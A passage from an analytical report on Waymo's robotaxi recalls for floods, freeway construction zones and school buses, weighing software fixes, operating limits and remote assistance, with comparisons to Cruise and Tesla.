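Of these failures, the floods are the most plausibly linked to new climates, because Waymo's cars encountered floods more often as it expanded into wetter cities. But the cars were already vulnerable to floods. Floods had trapped them in Phoenix, one of Waymo's oldest markets, before the company lost the car in San Antonio about two months after opening service there. Floods later trapped cars in San Francisco too.

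Waymo's public service didn't include freeways until November 2025, and the first entries Waymo listed came five months later. The recall report that NHTSA published in July covers systems dating back to March 17, 2022, the same starting date as in the flood recall. This suggests that both weaknesses were in the fifth-generation system from the start and that expansion exposed them, although a range of production dates doesn't prove when a defect first appeared.

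The public accounts of the collision involving a police officer don't give enough detail to tell whether new markets or a larger fleet contributed to it. Officers direct traffic in both old and new markets, and Waymo's cars encounter more of them as the fleet grows.

Koopman expects each tenfold increase in a fleet's size to turn a new set of rare situations into regular problems. Waymo's recalls allow a rough check, because the number of vehicles they covered grew almost exactly tenfold, from 444 in February 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026. The first three recalls in that period were about collisions, while the next five were mostly about closures, laws, orders and dangerous roads.

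This fits Koopman's rule well, but it is only one company and one tenfold increase. He had also seen the early failures when he wrote, so he was partly describing what had already happened. Waymo changed its software, cities and types of road while adding cars, and there is no way to separate the effects of those changes from the recalls.

### What each remedy leaves unsolved

Waymo has used three kinds of remedy, often together: new software, tighter operating limits and changes to remote assistance.

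New software is the only fix that can make the car itself drive better, but it is slow. About eight weeks passed between the first known event behind the school bus recall and the day every car had the update. For the freeway entries of May 18, it took six weeks. An update can also introduce a new fault, which is how the school bus defect began.

Retraining may also simply fail to correct a bad habit, as Koopman suspects happened with the school buses.

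Operating limits work much faster. Waymo restricted its cars the same day it lost one in San Antonio. But as with the floods, a limit protects a car only from hazards the company knows about. Waymo also has a commercial reason to lift the limits as soon as it can.

Remote help is the most flexible remedy, since a person can make sense of a scene that no engineer planned for, but it is slow. Koopman estimates that a remote worker may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated situation. At 65 mph a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so a remote worker can help a car leave a freeway construction zone but will rarely stop it from entering. Remote help is more useful for a stationary car, provided that not too many others need it at once.

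The June 2026 recall combined new software, better planning for closures and more remote assistance, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

In June, Phil & Junko on AV Safety's *Weekly News*, a newsletter that Koopman co-writes, argued that each of Waymo's recent recalls had followed a quick fix that failed. Koopman makes the same argument about the freeway recall in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*.

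The dates support this for the freeways, where restrictions in April did not prevent the entries in May that led to the recall. They mostly support it for school buses, because a car in Austin passed a bus on December 1, the day before Waymo decided on a recall. They don't support it for the floods, where Waymo's first known restrictions and its recall decision came within four days of each other, and cars got stuck in Atlanta afterwards. The broader point still holds, because the first fix was not enough in any of the three cases.

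One reason may be that the remedies are tailored closely to the last incident. The flood recall is limited to faster roads, the June recall to freeway construction zones, and one of the November recalls to intersections. After the power cut, Stanford CIS urged Waymo to explain what had gone wrong and how it would reduce the risk of similar and analogous incidents. Waymo's public recall reports describe what went wrong fairly well but rarely address how to prevent related incidents.

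### Cruise, Tesla and other operators

Cruise blocked emergency crews and had its permits restricted by California's DMV before Waymo did. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after a pedestrian crash that Cruise failed to report fully.

The freeway ban of November 2026 was much narrower than Cruise's penalty in 2023, and Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on other roads. A milder penalty was reasonable because Waymo reported no injuries in its freeway incidents and there is no evidence that it hid the incidents. The DMV also had no power in 2023 to order Cruise off only one type of road, so the difference does not prove that the department took Waymo's failures lightly.

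Tesla is the rival with the most relevant public figures. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reported early in 2026 that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin had logged 14 crashes since the previous summer, a rate nearly four times that of human drivers. That comparison is probably too harsh, because human drivers often don't report minor bumps. Of the five latest crashes, one happened while the Tesla was stationary, one at 4 mph, and two when a car backed into an object. Still, the figures don't suggest that Tesla is doing better than Waymo.

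The crash figures also leave out the failures compared here, such as blocked streets and closed lanes. No rival appears to publish a record of these failures comparable to Waymo's, and all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help. A smaller service would have fewer such failures even if its cars drove worse. Koopman, who estimated that most of the other fleets had tens of cars, expects any company that grows to Waymo's size to struggle with the same problems.
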